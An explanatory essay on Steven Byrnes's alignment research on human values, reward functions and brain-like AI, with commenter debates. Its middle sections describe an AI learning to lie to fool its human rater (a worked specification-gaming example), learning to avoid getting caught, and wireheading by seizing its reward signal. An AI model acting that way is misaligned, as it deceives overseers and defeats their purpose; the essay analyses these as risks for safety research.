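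### Is there anything to learn about?

Some commenters doubted that values exist apart from reward. One asked how a person could attribute their disgust at a food to something other than their values if values are only a construct that people infer from their rewards. On this view, reflection may change only how someone describes themselves. Or the new description may feed back into the brain's reward circuits and make the food less disgusting, in which case the person has partly chosen their values rather than discovered them.

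Wentworth replied that values could be like a computer-generated apple shown on a television, with rewards as the screen. No real apple exists, but a viewer can still learn about the one on the screen and predict that a spot on it will be there a minute later. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, the viewer will conclude that the television has a fault, not that the apple has changed.

The commenter answered that without a real apple, nobody can be certain that the blue half isn't part of the picture. If someone who loves singing falls ill and finds singing meaningless, we could say illness has distorted their rewards, or that they value singing only when healthy. Wentworth considered this ordinary uncertainty. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would be slightly unsure of the temperature in the equation that describes the particles. He suggested that two people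 with similar rewards might reach different conclusions about their values because they started from different assumptions.

The comparison with a gas is only partly convincing. Uncertainty about the temperature shrinks towards zero as the number of particles grows, but both descriptions of the singer fit the same rewards, so more rewards of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people may reason as though they had definite values even if nothing corresponds to those values. Their proposal could therefore correctly describe how people think even if there are no underlying values for alignment researchers to find.

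### A new preference or a new situation?

Another commenter argued that someone who tries escamoles and dislikes them has learned about escamoles, not about their own values. The commenter also argued that a teenager who later abandons an ideal has changed, rather than discovered what they valued all along.

Another reader asked the commenter whether he would also say that people's preferences change arbitrarily when they want different foods on different days. The reader thought it more natural to say that their situation had changed, so a different food was now better for them. The commenter replied that when people want something different for dinner from what they had for lunch, their values haven't changed, though a lasting change in taste might be a change of values. He also denied that people have a fixed numerical ranking of foods.

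For food, homeostatic theory offers a way to tell whether a person's rewards have changed or only their situation. In this theory, each bite of a meal is less rewarding than the one before, so what a person wants can change within minutes even though the reward function stays the same. A researcher can estimate that function from someone's past choices and test whether it predicts today's choice from their hunger and recent meals. If it does, only the situation has changed. If the researcher has to change the function to fit the choice, for example by moving the set point, the person's rewards have changed. This test is much harder to apply to a teenager's ideals, because nobody knows which internal quantities to measure.

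### Why Byrnes studies the question

Byrnes works on the safety of a hypothetical AI that would learn by the same general principles as the human brain and could become more intelligent than people. He thinks its motives would depend heavily on the reward function its programmers wrote and on how far learning corrected its value function to match that reward function.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates the power of the reward function with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. AlphaZero gets better and better at winning if it receives 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and at losing if the programmers swap the two numbers. Choosing the right reward is harder outside a game. For example, programmers can apply a penalty for lying only to the lies they detect, so in practice it penalises getting caught.

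More learning can make this problem worse. Suppose an honest answer earns an AI a reward of 1, while a lie that fools the person rating it earns 2. The AI starts by valuing honest answers at 1 and lies at 0, and its learning rate is 0.4. After one successful lie, the value of lying rises to 0.8. After a second, it reaches 1.28, and the AI chooses to lie. This is *specification gaming*, in which a system earns the reward its designers specified but defeats their purpose. If the programmers had stopped the learning after the first lie, the AI would still choose honest answers.

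In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers limits of this kind but thinks that stopping all such learning at a fixed time is too crude. An AI may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to be honest, because people react at once when they catch a lie. Values that no longer change also create another problem. Suppose programmers give an AI a strong, permanent desire for "human flourishing". As the AI learns more and invents new technology, it will meet situations that fit some of its associations with that phrase and not others. A person in doubt could imagine the situation and consult their innate reactions, but the AI would not have those human reactions.

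Byrnes returns to this dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards letting the AI's values keep changing, since people already live with that risk.

Byrnes also looks to human compassion for ideas. In his 2025 thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers to get your spouse a small bubble tea if you destroy a planet of happy aliens. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out or punish him. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present and pauses that learning when they are not. If so, people would not unlearn compassion just because a distant victim never complains.

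In 2026, he wrote that he had overstated the importance of these pauses, which by themselves produce phobias and excessive caution rather than kindness. He now places more importance on what the reward function responds to. In a compassionate person, just believing that the aliens are suffering brings a negative reward. Like the hedonic signal in Byrnes's circuit, this reward is innate but depends on learned inputs. To reproduce it in an AI, programmers would have to identify which of the AI's thoughts concern other people's feelings, which is much harder than detecting a smile.

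Even a successful copy might not be safe. Byrnes worries that a powerful AI rewarded only for other people's pleasure might put everyone on heroin drips. He would therefore add a reward for other people's approval, which he thinks develops in humans into pride in being honest and helpful. He considers this only a possible starting point.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning. The commenter argued that for most of history people saw slaves suffer every day and felt little compassion, whereas some people now feel strongly about ideas that philosophers worked out only in recent centuries. If so, an AI with human-like rewards would also need something like a good upbringing. Byrnes agrees that culture matters but thinks that genes explain a large part of what motivates adults.

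### Would such an AI pursue reward itself?

An AI that wanted reward for its own sake might try to take control of its reward signal. Researchers call this *wireheading*. Whether an AI would want to do this depends on how it evaluates its plans. Suppose a drug would bring a reward of 10, but an agent's learned value for taking it is −1. An agent that chooses by predicting rewards will take the drug as soon as it learns of the effect, while one that chooses by its learned values will refuse, even if it knows how large the reward would be.

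Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to choose actions using its learned values. He gives himself as an example: he knows cocaine would cause intense feelings, but he has never tried it and is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it. People become addicted through using the drug. A critic argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would pursue reward if it chose actions by estimating the total reward to come. The two positions are compatible because they concern different designs. Animals seem to rely on learned values at least some of the time. Even when full, Balleine's rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer went to collect.

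An AI that consults its learned values could still end up wireheading. If learning made those values match reward perfectly, the AI would value whatever produced the most reward, including tampering with the reward signal. Byrnes therefore wants the value function to learn from reward without matching it completely. His argument is about a hypothetical design and does not establish what today's language models pursue.

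### Could researchers read out the brain's reward function?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes inferring the brain's reward function. If the learned-estimate account is right, the brain has such a function, and Byrnes would look for it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers could not identify it from choices alone, because potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy. A map of the innate circuits might not be enough either. If those circuits respond to learned predictions of goosebumps or laughter, researchers would also need to know what each person has learned to associate with those reactions.

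Under the weak context-only account, researchers would have to measure a person's bodily state, goals and alternatives as well as their choices. The strong account implies that no fixed reward function exists. Researchers could still predict preferences, but only by modeling them together with the person's state and the available options.

Byrnes gives an example of preferences that depend on which options are compared. A person might choose five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones over the five lovely plates alone, because the extra plates are free. They might also choose five decent plates over the larger set, because the decent plates have a higher average quality. But they would choose the five lovely plates over the five decent ones, so their preferences form a cycle. Byrnes knows of no experiment with exactly these choices but finds the pattern plausible, because the first choice draws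 attention to the free extra plates and the other two to how attractive each set is.

An AI that had seen only one of these choices could easily misjudge the others. Byrnes expects intelligent people to resolve such circular preferences when they notice them, because doing so lets them satisfy more of their preferences at once. That would give an AI a reason to consider what a person would want after reflection. But if the strong account is right, the person has no stored ranking of the plates, and reflection creates one.

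The work Byrnes has described since 2024 is mostly theoretical. That year he published a sketch of the circuits behind human social instincts, which he says needs far more experimental data, especially maps of how neurons connect. In December 2025, he complained that almost nobody who combines neuroscience with AI studies the reward function itself. In 2026, he thought a complete wiring diagram of a human brain might provide a detailed model of human emotions, after a great deal of work to interpret it. For now, he plans to look for clues in how people's personalities differ, since he thinks innate drives vary in strength from person to person.

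He is sceptical of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, because an AI would still have to work out which parts of its model of the world correspond to a person and that person's values. He also doubts that having an AI learn what someone wants at the moment, and then want the same thing, would do much to prevent a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI.

In the comments on *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes acknowledges that it is controversial even to say that the brain does reinforcement learning. He says the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh dislikes the term because it suggests that reward is something in the environment and that the brain maximises a discounted sum of future rewards. Neither objection rules out a reward function that the brain computes from internal signals, which is the kind Byrnes hopes to find.
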